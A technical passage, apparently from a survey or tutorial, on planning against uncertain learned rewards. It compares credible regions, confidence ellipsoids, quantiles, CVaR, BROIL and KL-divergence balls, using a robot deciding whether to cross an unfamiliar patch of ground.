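For N up to k this equals 1. With 20 unfamiliar features and 20 samples, there is always some combination that looks good under every candidate, although its true chance of being bad is one half. If the robot can produce this combination, the worst-case planner will treat it as a safe gain. The chance that such a combination exists is still exactly one half at 40 samples, and falls to about 0.4% at 60. The scenario theorem has a similar limitation, since its bound of n/(N + 1) is below 1 only once N reaches n.

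Hadfield-Menell and colleagues probably ran into this kind of problem in their preliminary comparison for Lavaland. They found that planning was much more reliable when it took the minimum separately at each step than when it took one minimum for the whole route. They attributed this to the sample being only a rough picture of the posterior. With separate minima, the worst case for each type of terrain can come from a different sample, but a single minimum needs one sample that captures the worst case for every type at once. If the weights of five terrains are independent, a single draw has a one in 100,000 chance of falling in the worst tenth for all five. With 50 draws, there is a 97% chance that each terrain has at least one draw in its own worst tenth. The same objection applies to reward-model ensembles, which are small groups of separately trained reward networks.

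A sample can be too small to guarantee a low risk and still be large enough to make the planner too cautious. The harder version of Lavaland had 50 raw features. For a planner with that many, one of Alamo and colleagues' formulas gives about 1,900 independent draws for a 5% risk with β = 0.00001. At Brown and Niekum's thinning rate, this would take about 38,000 steps of the random walk, with a planning problem to solve at each step. If a feature's weight has a normal posterior, the lowest of 1,900 draws is expected to be about 3.4 standard deviations below the mean, which is low enough to make the robot take the detour if the feature is the patch in the yard.

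## Credible and confidence regions

With raw posterior samples, how cautious the planner is depends on the number of draws. With a region, the engineer first sets the level of caution by picking a probability, say 95%, and then looks for a set of candidate rewards that contains the true one with that probability. Samples are then used only to estimate the region's boundary, and drawing more makes that estimate more precise.

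A 95% credible region holds 95% of the posterior probability, so the true reward lies inside it with probability 95%, given the prior and the evidence. A 95% confidence region needs no prior. It comes from a procedure that produces a set containing the true reward for at least 95% of possible datasets, whatever that reward is. Gupta (2015), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explains the difference with a manager who stocks many products and wants to limit shortages. A guarantee based on the posterior limits shortages among products with identical sales records, whose true demand may differ, while a confidence guarantee limits them among products with identical true demand, whose sales records differ by chance. A robot usually has one designer and one body of evidence, so a credible region suits it better, provided the prior is reasonable.

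### The smallest region with a given probability

Many different regions hold 95% of a posterior. The usual choice is the highest-density region, which contains every candidate reward whose posterior density reaches some threshold c:

$$W = \{\, w : P(w \mid \text{evidence}) \ge c \,\}.$$

The engineer sets the density threshold c as high as possible while W still holds 95% of the probability. No other region with the same probability has a smaller volume (*On Exact Bayesian Credible Sets for Classification and Pattern Recognition*, 2023). Any other such region must replace some candidates above the threshold with candidates below it, which take up more volume for the same probability because their density is lower.

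A region with a small volume can still lead to a poor plan, because whether it includes a danger depends on the danger's density as well as its probability. Suppose the posterior for the patch in the yard gives 97% to ordinary material, with θ normal around 0 and a standard deviation of 4, and 3% to lava, with θ somewhere near −50. If the lava part also has a standard deviation of 4, its density is below the threshold everywhere, and the 95% region leaves lava out. If its standard deviation is 1, the density near −50 is four times as high, so the region includes a narrow range of values there and the robot takes the detour. The probability of lava is 3% in both cases, but in the second the engineer is more certain how bad lava would be.

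For a list of separate candidates, a credible region contains the most probable ones, added in order of posterior probability until their total passes a chosen level q. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that selects possible models of its world, rewards included, in this way and then plans for the worst case over them. The agent can also hand control to a human mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that if q is high enough, the agent very probably never causes an event of a kind that has not happened before.

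The credible level q has to be high enough to keep the true model in the set as evidence accumulates. If the true model drops out, its posterior probability is at most 1 − q. Misleading evidence can lower the true model's probability, but the chance that it ever falls below a fraction δ of its prior value is at most δ. Setting q = 1 − δ × (prior probability of the true model) keeps the true model in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. If the prior gives the true model one chance in a million and δ is 1%, q has to be 99.999999%. At that level, the set will usually also contain a great many far-fetched models.

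At lower levels, the ranking depends on how finely the list splits similar models. A lava model with 3% of the probability ranks first, and so is in the 95% set, if a hundred variants of harmless gravel share the other 97%. If a single gravel model has the whole 97%, the 95% set contains only that model.

### The worst return over an ellipsoid

When the posterior is normal, with mean ŵ and covariance matrix Σ, its surfaces of equal density are ellipsoids. (The covariance matrix lists the variance of each weight and how each pair of weights varies together.) The highest-density region is then

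$$W = \{\, w : (w - \hat{w})^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (w - \hat{w}) \le \kappa^2 \,\},$$

where the radius κ counts standard deviations. Every candidate in it has the form w = ŵ + Σ^{1/2}u, with u a vector of length at most κ. Under that candidate, a plan with feature expectations μ returns

$$w \cdot \mu = \hat{w} \cdot \mu + u \cdot \left(\Sigma^{1/2} \mu\right).$$

Only the last term depends on the candidate. It is lowest when u points directly away from Σ^{1/2}μ and has the full length κ, so

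$$\min_{w \in W} w \cdot \mu \;=\; \hat{w} \cdot \mu \;-\; \kappa \sqrt{\mu^{\top} \Sigma\, \mu}.$$

The square root is the standard deviation of the plan's return under the posterior. The worst return over an ellipsoid is therefore the mean return minus κ standard deviations. This derivation does not require a normal posterior. Normality matters only when κ is taken from a statistical table.

The expression is concave in μ, so standard optimization software can find the best plan. It also treats independent risks differently from repeated ones. A route that crosses two patches of the same unknown material has a standard deviation of 8 in the yard's units. If the patches are unrelated materials, the standard deviation is 5.7, because they are unlikely to both be bad.

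The yard's shortcut has a mean return of −10 and a standard deviation of 4, so its worst return is −10 − 4κ. This equals the detour's worst return at κ = 2.5. If θ is the only uncertain weight, the 95% radius is κ = 1.96. The shortcut's worst return is then −17.8, and the robot takes the shortcut.

### Finding the radius by sorting

Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give a recipe for the radius that needs only posterior samples. They used it for unknown transition probabilities, with the sum of absolute differences as the distance. For an ellipsoid of reward weights it becomes:

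1. Draw m weight vectors from the posterior, and compute their average ŵ and covariance Σ.
2. Compute each sample's distance from the average, $d_i = \sqrt{(w_i - \hat{w})^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (w_i - \hat{w})}$.
3. Sort the distances from smallest to largest.
4. Use the distance at position 0.95m as κ.

The method works for any measure of distance. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019) applies it to distances that weight some coordinates more than others. *Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities* (Ma, Chen and Chen, 2025) also chooses the smallest ball that reaches a target posterior probability, in a model of several investment accounts whose decisions affect one another.

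This set stabilizes as m grows because its radius is a quantile. The worst case stabilizes for the same reason when a planner discards a fixed share of its draws. In the yard, the radius is typically within about 0.06 of 1.96 with 1,000 draws and within about 0.02 with 10,000. With only 100 draws, the robot takes the detour in fewer than 1% of runs, compared with 46% when the lowest draw sets the worst case.

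A 95% region also depends much less on the shape of the tail. With 10,000 raw samples, the lowest θ ranged from about −7 to −70, depending on the tail. The 95% regions for the uniform, Student's t and normal posteriors end at −6.6, −7.3 and −7.8, and the robot takes the shortcut under all three.

With fewer samples than features, the estimated covariance gives some combinations of features a variance of exactly zero. The ellipsoid is then flat in those directions, and the planner treats those combinations as perfectly known. A small raw sample can cause the same false certainty if every draw happens to rate some combination as good.

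### What each extra feature costs

The radius depends on how many weights are uncertain. For a normal posterior, the squared distance of a draw from the centre, measured in standard deviations, is a sum with one term per feature, and each term averages 1. With d features, a typical draw therefore lies about √d standard deviations from the centre, and a region that holds 95% of the draws needs a larger radius than that.

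Suppose the engineer adds features to the yard's reward, each with an independent normal weight. The features describe puddles, leaf piles and other things away from both routes, so they don't affect the returns of the shortcut or the detour.

| Uncertain features | 95% radius κ | Shortcut's worst return | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | −17.8 | Shortcut |
| 2 | 2.45 | −19.8 | Shortcut |
| 3 | 2.80 | −21.2 | Detour |
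| 10 | 4.28 | −27.1 | Detour |
| 100 | 11.2 | −54.6 | Detour |

Adding two features that neither route touches makes the robot abandon the shortcut. The posterior for the patch is unchanged, but the ellipsoid now has to hold 95% of the draws in three dimensions at once, so it extends further in every direction. The worst case is the ellipsoid's lowest value for the patch, which is θ = −11.2 with three features. The interval from −11.2 to 11.2 holds 99.5% of the patch's posterior. With ten features, the chance that the true return falls below the stated worst case is about one in 100,000, although the engineer asked for 95%.

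If no available plan involves a feature, the engineer can drop it before building the region. In a larger yard, some other route probably crosses the puddles, so the engineer has to keep that feature.

A radius whose guarantee assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution can need far more data to shrink than a credible radius does. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026), a framework for choosing investments, compares the two. The credible radius shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes four times the data. In 25 dimensions, the other radius shrinks with the 25th root, so halving it takes about 34 million times the data.

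### A guarantee for the chosen plan only

If the true reward is in W, every plan returns at least its worst case over W. A region that covers the true reward with 95% probability therefore gives a guarantee for all plans at once, but the robot needs one only for the plan it carries out.

For a single plan, the natural figure is the 5% quantile of its return, known in finance as the value at risk. With a normal posterior it is

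$$\hat{w} \cdot \mu - 1.645 \sqrt{\mu^{\top} \Sigma\, \mu}.$$

The multiplier is 1.645 for any number of features. Even with one feature, it is below 1.96, because an interval of 1.96 standard deviations also leaves out the best 2.5% of outcomes, which don't hurt the planner. In the yard, the shortcut's figure is still −16.6, and adding puddles doesn't change it.

The ellipsoid is so much more cautious because the plan also meets its stated return under many candidates outside it. The plan meets that return under every candidate on the ellipsoid's side of a flat boundary that touches the ellipsoid. With 100 features, that side also contains almost all of the 5% that the ellipsoid leaves out.

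The 95% statement holds for the plan the planner finds by searching, as it does for any other plan, because the search has a definite result once the evidence is fixed. Searching was a problem with raw samples because the planner could exploit gaps in them, but here the probabilities come from the posterior itself, which has no such gaps. Coverage is worth requiring when someone will choose the plan later, using new evidence about the reward, because the guarantee must then hold for plans nobody has picked yet.

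An uncertainty set that has to protect only one known plan can be tiny. Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, point out that such a set needs only to touch the boundary where the plan's value equals the quantile. In the yard example, a set containing only θ = −6.6 has a posterior probability of zero but still gives a correct 95% guarantee for the shortcut.

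Petrik and Russell built an algorithm on this idea. It starts with a guess at the values of the states the agent might reach next. For each state and action, it finds the required quantile of the average next value, then builds the smallest ball that reaches it. It solves the planning problem with those balls and checks whether they also protect the resulting values. If they don't, it adds those values to its list of guesses and builds larger balls. The loop may never finish, in which case the algorithm can fall back on credible regions.

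Petrik and Russell compared these adapted sets with credible regions and with confidence regions from Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that needs no prior. The simplest test had one state, one action and five possible next states, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. They drew 200 simulated datasets of each size and 1,000 posterior samples per dataset. They counted a violation whenever the stated lower limit exceeded the true return. Their target was 95% confidence, so a method with the right amount of caution has violations about 5% of the time.

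| Method | Violations in the single-state test |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding confidence regions | 0% |
| Credible regions | 0% |
| Adapted sets | About 5% |

The adapted sets also gave the tightest limits of the three. In two complete decision problems, a standard benchmark called RiverSwim and a model of a growing animal population, they again gave tighter limits than credible regions. But all the robust methods had violations 0% of the time, so even the adapted sets were too cautious. Russel and Petrik had seen the same in their earlier paper and attributed it partly to dividing the permitted 5% among all the states and actions, and partly to letting the worst case differ from state to state.

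In all these experiments the transition probabilities were uncertain and the rewards were known, which is the reverse of the reward-design problem. The argument carries over because each step depends on the dot product of the unknown probabilities with the known values of the next states, just as the return is the dot product of the unknown reward weights with the plan's known feature expectations. Uncertain rewards are easier to handle. An error in a transition probability changes which states the agent visits later, so Petrik and Russell had to work state by state. With linear rewards, one quantile of the total return is enough, and the 5% doesn't have to be divided.

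Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested quantiles with uncertain rewards in a driving simulation. The only demonstration was 100 steps of safe driving. They used posterior samples to rank three driving policies by a 95% quantile of the regret, with an allowance for sampling error. For comparison, they also ranked the policies by the worst regret over all weight vectors of a fixed size, however improbable.

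| Driving policy | Average collisions | Quantile limit on regret | Worst-case limit on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The quantile ranked the policies correctly. The worst-case limit ranked the only safe policy as the most dangerous, because the driver in the demonstration changed lanes at random and the safe policy mostly stayed in one lane. Collisions are rare even for a bad driver, so they affected the feature counts less than lane choice did. This is a small test with only three policies, but it clearly shows that a worst case over improbable rewards can lead to the wrong plan.

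### The smallest set that protects every plan

A planner still needs a set to optimize against, and the plan isn't known in advance. Gupta therefore asks for a convex set that protects each plan μ separately, meaning that the plan's worst return over the set is no higher than the 5% quantile of its return. *Data-driven Approximation of Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints using Bayesian Credible Intervals* (Chen, Ma and Ji, 2023) uses a closely related condition for problems in which the probability distribution is uncertain.

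With a normal posterior, the ellipsoid of radius 1.645 meets Gupta's condition exactly, and every other convex set that meets the condition contains it. The ellipsoid contains 90% of the posterior probability with one uncertain feature, 56% with three and about 1% with ten. With ten features, the true reward is therefore almost certainly outside the set, but each plan's guarantee still holds with 95% probability.

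For other posteriors a smallest set may not exist. Gupta's general solution keeps the ellipsoid and enlarges it. A standard inequality says that a quantity with any distribution falls more than k standard deviations below its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + k²). Setting that to ε gives the radius

$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon}},$$

which is 4.36 for ε = 5%. It requires only the posterior's mean and covariance, and it doesn't grow with the number of features. For a normal posterior, the radius of the 95% credible region is smaller up to ten features and larger from eleven onwards. In the yard, though, a radius of 4.36 gives the shortcut a worst return of −27.4, so the robot takes the detour. Here the extra caution comes from refusing to assume anything about the tail.

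Gupta also proves that as data accumulate, any credible region ends up larger than the smallest possible set in at least one direction. At the 5% level, it is at least 1.70 times as large in that direction with three uncertain dimensions, 2.60 times with ten and 3.41 times with twenty. The general solution is at most 2.65 times as large as the smallest possible set in any number of dimensions. These results apply when the quantity to protect is linear in the unknowns, as return is in the reward weights, or more generally when it curves in the required direction. For one particular quadratic function, the advantage over credible regions disappears.

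The proof assumes that posteriors become nearly normal as data accumulate. This assumption is reasonable for grass and dirt, which are common in the training maps. It doesn't apply to the patch, whose posterior is still the same as its prior, so a multiplier of 1.645 is right only if that prior was normal.

### Shape, and the difficulty of optimizing a quantile

A region that covers the true reward need not be an ellipsoid. In the three-feature yard, the set of all weight vectors with θ between −7.8 and 7.8, with the other two weights unrestricted, also holds 95% of the posterior. This region has infinite volume, yet the shortcut's worst return is back to −17.8 and the robot takes it. The smallest region gave a worse plan because a plan's worst return depends on the region's width in the direction of the plan's feature expectations, not its volume. The unrestricted region would be useless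 for a route through puddles.

Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, using an uncertain transition to three states whose rewards are 0.25, 0.25 and −1. They built two sets of roughly equal volume, each holding 80% of the posterior. The set that treated the three probabilities alike guaranteed a return of −0.06, while the set that was narrower in the direction that changes the return guaranteed 0.16. In RiverSwim, Russel and colleagues raised the return guaranteed with 95% confidence from 2,278 to 21,591 by weighting the distance according to the values of the next states.

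It would be simpler to skip the set and search directly for the plan with the best quantile:

$$\max_{\pi,\, y} \; y \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\left(w \cdot \mu(\pi) \ge y \mid \text{evidence}\right) \ge 95\%.$$

Behzadian and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Delage and Mannor that this is NP-hard when transition probabilities are uncertain, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

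With uncertain rewards and a normal posterior, the problem is easy, because the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations is concave. Other posteriors can break this. Imagine two 10-step shortcuts across different patches. Each patch independently has a 4% chance of being lava, with θ = −100, and is otherwise harmless. For either shortcut alone, lava is rarer than 5%, so the 5% quantile of the return is −10. Now let the robot choose between them by coin toss. The chance that at least one patch is lava is 7.8%, and the average return is then −60 or lower. The quantile for the mixture is −60, although both of its ingredients score −10. A search that improves a plan in small steps can get stuck on one side of such a dip. Brown and Niekum did search this way in a small navigation task, changing the action in one state at a time until no single change lowered the quantile of the regret. The result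 avoided a suspect kind of terrain, but the method can't show that no better plan exists. (CVaR doesn't have this problem.)

Convex sets are used partly to avoid this difficulty. Planning against an ellipsoid is tractable, and if the radius is chosen correctly, the worst return over the ellipsoid is a safe substitute for the quantile.

### Reward models learned from comparisons

Developers of language models commonly train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a version in which the reward is linear in d fixed features, such as the numbers a language model computes just before its last layer. They fit the weights ŵ that make the observed choices most probable, and put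 a confidence ellipsoid around them:

$$W = \left\{ w : \sqrt{(w - \hat{w})^{\top} (\Sigma_D + \lambda I)(w - \hat{w})} \le \rho \right\}, \qquad \rho = C\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}.$$

Here n is the number of comparisons, 1 − δ is the confidence level, and B is an assumed limit on the length of the weight vector. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the ellipsoid bounded. The matrix Σ_D averages the products of feature differences within the compared pairs. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where people have often compared responses that differ, because Σ_D is large there.

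The worst return has the same form as before, an estimate minus a radius times a measure of uncertainty:

$$\hat{w} \cdot (\mu - v) \;-\; \rho\,\sqrt{(\mu - v)^{\top} (\Sigma_D + \lambda I)^{-1} (\mu - v)}.$$

The vector v is a reference point, and Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. Comparisons provide information only about differences in reward, so if every response has the same amount of a feature, they provide no information about its weight. Without v, the formula would then penalize every plan heavily for a feature that can't affect the choice between them.

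Caution can be provably necessary here. In one example with four possible actions, choosing the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. If the planner instead chooses the action with the highest worst-case reward, then with high probability the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

The formula shows how the radius should scale but is hard to use for setting an actual radius. Zhu and colleagues leave the constant C unspecified, and 1/γ grows exponentially with the largest reward the model allows, reaching about 150 when that reward is 5. The dependence on dimension also returns, since ρ grows with √d to cover every plan at once. When the reward model is a full neural network, Zhu and colleagues say the method may not be directly implementable. They see the common practice of keeping a trained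 model close to its starting point as a rough replacement.

A confidence region needs no prior, but it still needs an assumption about features that no comparison involves. For such a feature, Σ_D is zero and the square root in the worst-return formula is 1/√λ per unit of the feature. Since ρ is at least C√λ·B, the penalty per unit is at least C·B, however many comparisons people make about other things. If the patch in the yard never appears in a comparison, its worst-case weight therefore depends mainly on B. With C = 1 and plenty of data on everything else, the robot takes the shortcut if B is 8 and the detour if B is 12.

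## Reweighting the posterior with tail averages and KL balls

A credible region treats every candidate reward as either in or out, so a candidate just outside it has no effect on the plan however bad it is. An alternative is to keep the whole posterior and let the adversary change the probabilities. The members of the uncertainty set are then probability distributions over candidate rewards. The adversary starts from the posterior P and moves probability towards candidates under which the plan does badly, within some budget. The planner maximizes the lowest expected return:

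$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q}\left[w \cdot \mu(\pi)\right],$$

where 𝒬 is the set of distributions the budget allows.

With linear rewards, a plan's expected return under Q is the dot product of Q's mean weight vector and the plan's feature expectations. Worst-case planning over a set of distributions therefore produces the same plan as worst-case planning over the set of their mean rewards. In the yard, the robot abandons the shortcut if the adversary can lower the mean of θ, the weight of the unfamiliar patch, from 0 to −10.

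### A cap on each candidate's weight

One simple budget lets the adversary multiply any candidate's probability by at most 1/τ, for some fraction τ. With τ = 5%, no candidate can become more than twenty times as probable as it is under the posterior. The adversary does best by raising the worst candidate to its maximum, then the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The raised candidates are then the worst 5% of the posterior, and every other candidate has probability zero. The lowest expected return is therefore the average over the worst 5% of outcomes, which is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR) with tail fraction τ.

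For a list of candidates with posterior probabilities p_i and returns x_i = w_i·μ, Agrawal, Doko and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time*, give two equivalent formulas:

$$\text{CVaR}_\tau = \min_{q} \left\{ \sum_i q_i x_i \; : \; 0 \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{\tau}, \; \sum_i q_i = 1 \right\} = \max_{y} \left( y - \frac{1}{\tau} \sum_i p_i \max(0,\, y - x_i) \right).$$

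The first formula is the adversary's problem. To get the second, pick any number y and any allowed weights q. Since the weights add up to 1,

$$\sum_i q_i x_i = y - \sum_i q_i (y - x_i) \;\ge\; y - \sum_i q_i \max(0,\, y - x_i) \;\ge\; y - \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i p_i \max(0,\, y - x_i).$$

The first inequality drops the outcomes above y, and the second uses the cap, so the right-hand side is at most the tail average for every y. Both become equalities when y is the τ quantile of the returns and q is the adversary's best choice. Because the second formula is a maximum, the planner can search for the plan and y together, without solving for the adversary's q.

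For a normal posterior, CVaR is the mean return minus a fixed number of standard deviations, 2.06 for the worst 5% and 2.67 for the worst 1%. The yard's shortcut has a mean return of −10 and a standard deviation of 4. Its 5% CVaR is −18.3, so the robot takes the shortcut. At 1% it is −20.7, so the robot takes the detour. The plan switches at a tail fraction of about 1.6%. The multipliers don't depend on the number of features, so adding puddles and leaf piles that neither route touches doesn't change the plan, whereas it did with a 95% credible region.

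CVaR also depends on how bad the tail is. The earlier posterior gives a 3% probability to lava, with θ near −50, and 97% to ordinary material. The 5% quantile of the shortcut's return is −18.2, and it would be the same if θ for lava were −5,000. The 5% CVaR is about −44 because lava makes up three-fifths of the tail, so the robot takes the detour.

CVaR also lacks the dip that makes quantiles hard to optimize. It is the minimum over Q of the expected return, which is linear in the feature expectations for each Q, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. In the earlier example with two shortcuts, each with a 4% chance of lava, tossing a coin between them lowered the 5% quantile from −10 to −60. Each shortcut has a 5% CVaR of −90, and the coin toss raises it to about −62 because both shortcuts are unlikely to have lava.

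### BROIL

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, turned this into a planning method, BROIL, for robots that learn rewards from demonstrations. BROIL maximizes a blend of the average return and CVaR. With N posterior samples w₁ to w_N of equal weight and w̄ as their mean, its linear program is

$$\max_{\mu \in M,\; y,\; z} \; \lambda\, \bar{w} \cdot \mu + (1 - \lambda)\left( y - \frac{1}{\tau N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i \right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_i \ge y - w_i \cdot \mu, \;\; z_i \ge 0.$$

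Each z_i measures how far the plan's return under candidate i falls short of y. The planner optimizes only the mean reward at λ = 1 and only the tail at λ = 0.

The software needs M, the set of achievable feature expectations, as a list of linear constraints. BROIL writes these constraints in terms of u(s, a), the discounted frequency with which the plan takes action a in state s. For each state s, the total discounted visits must equal the state's starting probability plus γ times the discounted arrivals from all states, including s itself. Dividing u(s, a) by the total for s gives the probability of choosing a there, so the plan can be randomized. Solving a 60-by-60 gridworld (3,600 states) took about two minutes on a laptop.

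Brown and colleagues use the confidence level instead of the tail fraction, so their 0.99 is a tail fraction of 1% in this section. They used that setting in their first experiment, on when to replace machine parts. A machine passes through four states as it ages, and in each state the planner either replaces parts or does nothing. The discount factor was 0.95, and the machine was equally likely to start in any state. There were no demonstrations, so they drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior. The cost of replacing parts was normally distributed, and the cost of doing nothing followed a gamma distribution with a low average but a tail that lengthened as the machine aged.

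The planner with λ = 1 never replaced parts. With λ = 0, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third states and always did in the fourth. Planners with λ between 0 and 1 gave up a little average return for a large improvement in CVaR.

The second experiment used a gridworld with red and white cells of unknown reward and an exit in the bottom right corner. One demonstration suggested that white was better than red, but it didn't cover the top right, where the shortest path to the exit crosses red cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from the posterior, averaged over the worst 5%, and again used a discount factor of 0.95. They ran BROIL with two measures of performance, the plan's return and its return minus the demonstrator's.

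The planner that used only the mean reward cut through the red cells. With λ = 0 and plain returns, BROIL still took a shortcut through one red cell. Some candidates penalize white cells too, and red ones only slightly more, so a long path over white is also risky. With λ = 0 and returns relative to the demonstrator, BROIL avoided every red cell. Subtracting the demonstrator's return cancels much of the penalty for white cells, since the demonstrator also crossed them, and leaves red as the main risk. As λ rose, this version also began to take the shortcut. Whether the tail average uses plain or relative returns can therefore matter as much as the tail fraction.

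Both versions of BROIL had better returns across the posterior than maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and a max-min method that tries to match the demonstrator's feature counts. But Brown and colleagues measured returns on the same posterior that BROIL had optimized against, which favoured BROIL. The comparison shows how the plans differ but doesn't test them against a true reward.

### Larger problems and approximate posteriors

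A linear program needs a list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed and colleagues removed both requirements by training a policy with gradient steps. At each step they run the current policy, score those runs under every sampled reward, and find the threshold y. They then update the policy to increase the weighted sum of its returns under these rewards. Each reward's weight is its posterior probability multiplied by λ if the return is above y, or by λ + (1 − λ)/τ if it is at or below y.

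In one test, a simulated robot had to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border area. The only evidence was three comparisons between pairs of human demonstrations. With λ = 0.8 and a 5% tail, the robot collected 8.4 pieces per episode and spent 0.1 steps in the grey area. The best of five other methods collected 3.4 pieces, and a planner that used the posterior mean collected 1.6. These figures are averages over ten training runs. Javed and colleagues reported the best λ for their own method, so the gap is somewhat larger than a user should expect.

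In another test, a robot arm had to reach a target, sometimes past a region that it never entered in the demonstrations. The posterior for that region's weight ran from −1 to +1, much as it did for the patch in the yard. The posterior-mean planner spent an average of 13.5 steps per episode in the region, while the blended planner spent 1.7. Both spent about the same time on target.

In a navigation task, gradient training with pure caution (λ = 0) produced a policy with both a lower average return and a lower CVaR than training with λ = 0.2. Javed and colleagues think the abrupt change in weight at the threshold makes training unstable.

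Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested tail averages where the true reward was known. They generated 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds, each with five short demonstrations. They compared their method, QVIRL, which trains a neural network to approximate the posterior, with a random-walk sampler, which draws from the true posterior but takes much more compute. In the table, 0 is the return of a random plan and 100 is the return of the best plan under the true reward. The last two columns use the sampler's posterior for every plan.

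| Posterior used for planning | Objective | Return under the true reward | Average over the posterior | Average over the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk sampler | Mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Random-walk sampler | CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |

With accurate samples, optimizing CVaR lowered the average return by 4 points, raised the tail return by 2, and left the true return about the same. With the approximate posterior, it lowered the average return by 17 points and raised the tail return by less than 1. The standard errors in the last column are 2 to 4 points, so even the larger tail gain is uncertain. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward of a state 90% of the time, so its posterior was well calibrated overall. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that the posterior was less accurate in the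 tail, which is the only part CVaR uses.

### The KL ball

Another common budget limits the total change in the distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q}\left[\ln \frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on candidates that are improbable under P. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A KL ball of radius ρ contains every distribution whose divergence from the posterior is at most ρ.

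To find the lowest expected return in the ball, take a positive number η and consider the distribution that multiplies each candidate's probability by an exponential of its return:

$$Q_\eta(w) = \frac{P(w)\, e^{-X/\eta}}{\mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{-X/\eta}\right]}, \qquad X = w \cdot \mu.$$

Bad candidates gain probability and good ones lose it, more sharply when η is small. A divergence is never negative, so for any other distribution Q,

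$$0 \le \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q_\eta) = \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) + \frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[X]}{\eta} + \ln \mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{-X/\eta}\right].$$

Rearranging, and using the fact that KL(Q‖P) is at most ρ, gives a lower limit on the expected return for every η. The best of these limits is the worst case:

$$\min_{\text{KL}(Q \| P) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[X] \;=\; \max_{\eta > 0} \left( -\eta \ln \mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{-X/\eta}\right] - \eta \rho \right).$$

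If some η makes the divergence of Q_η exactly ρ, then Q_η is in the ball and attains the limit. The planner only has to search over one number to evaluate a plan, however many candidates there are. *Environmental CVA with KL-Robust Wrong-Way Risk* (2026) applies the same method to simulated credit losses, so its signs are reversed.

If the return has a normal posterior with mean m and standard deviation s, the logarithm in the formula equals −m/η + s²/(2η²). The expression to maximize becomes m − s²/(2η) − ηρ, which is highest at η = s/√(2ρ). Substituting this gives

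$$m - s\sqrt{2\rho}.$$

The worst distribution is the same normal curve moved down by √(2ρ) standard deviations. In the yard, the shortcut's worst expected return is −10 − 4√(2ρ). It reaches −20 when √(2ρ) = 2.5, so the robot switches to the detour at ρ = 3.125 nats.

A KL ball of radius ln(1/τ) contains every distribution that the cap allows. If no candidate's probability rises by a factor of more than 1/τ, then ln(Q/P) is at most ln(1/τ) everywhere, and so is its average under Q, which is the KL divergence. The ball's worst case is therefore at least as low as CVaR, the worst case under the cap. Agrawal and colleagues place both worst cases below the quantile. The values for the shortcut in the yard are as follows.

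| Measure of the shortcut's return | τ = 5% | τ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile | −16.6 | −19.3 |
| CVaR | −18.3 | −20.7 |
| KL ball of radius ln(1/τ) | −19.8 | −22.1 |

At 1%, the quantile still favours the shortcut, while the other two favour the detour.

The KL ball is more cautious than CVaR because it limits only an average, so the adversary can raise the weights of a few candidates by far more than CVaR's cap allows. With τ = 5%, the adversary can raise a 3% probability of lava to 60% under CVaR and to about 93% under the matching KL ball.

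A planner can also fix η and leave out the radius. It then maximizes the entropic risk measure, −η ln E[exp(−X/η)], which penalizes the adversary by η per nat of divergence but sets no limit on the divergence. Javed and colleagues tried this measure because, unlike CVaR, it has no abrupt threshold. Results were similar overall, though in the navigation task the most cautious robots trained with it crossed the edge of the risky region, while those trained with CVaR avoided it.

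### Back to the minimum over samples

Tail averages and KL balls can both reproduce the plain worst case over posterior samples. With N equally weighted samples, each has probability 1/N, and a tail fraction of τ lets the adversary raise that to at most 1/(τN). When τ is 1/N or less, the adversary can put all the weight on the worst sample. Doing the same in a KL ball takes a radius of at least ln N nats, which is about 6.9 nats for 1,000 samples.

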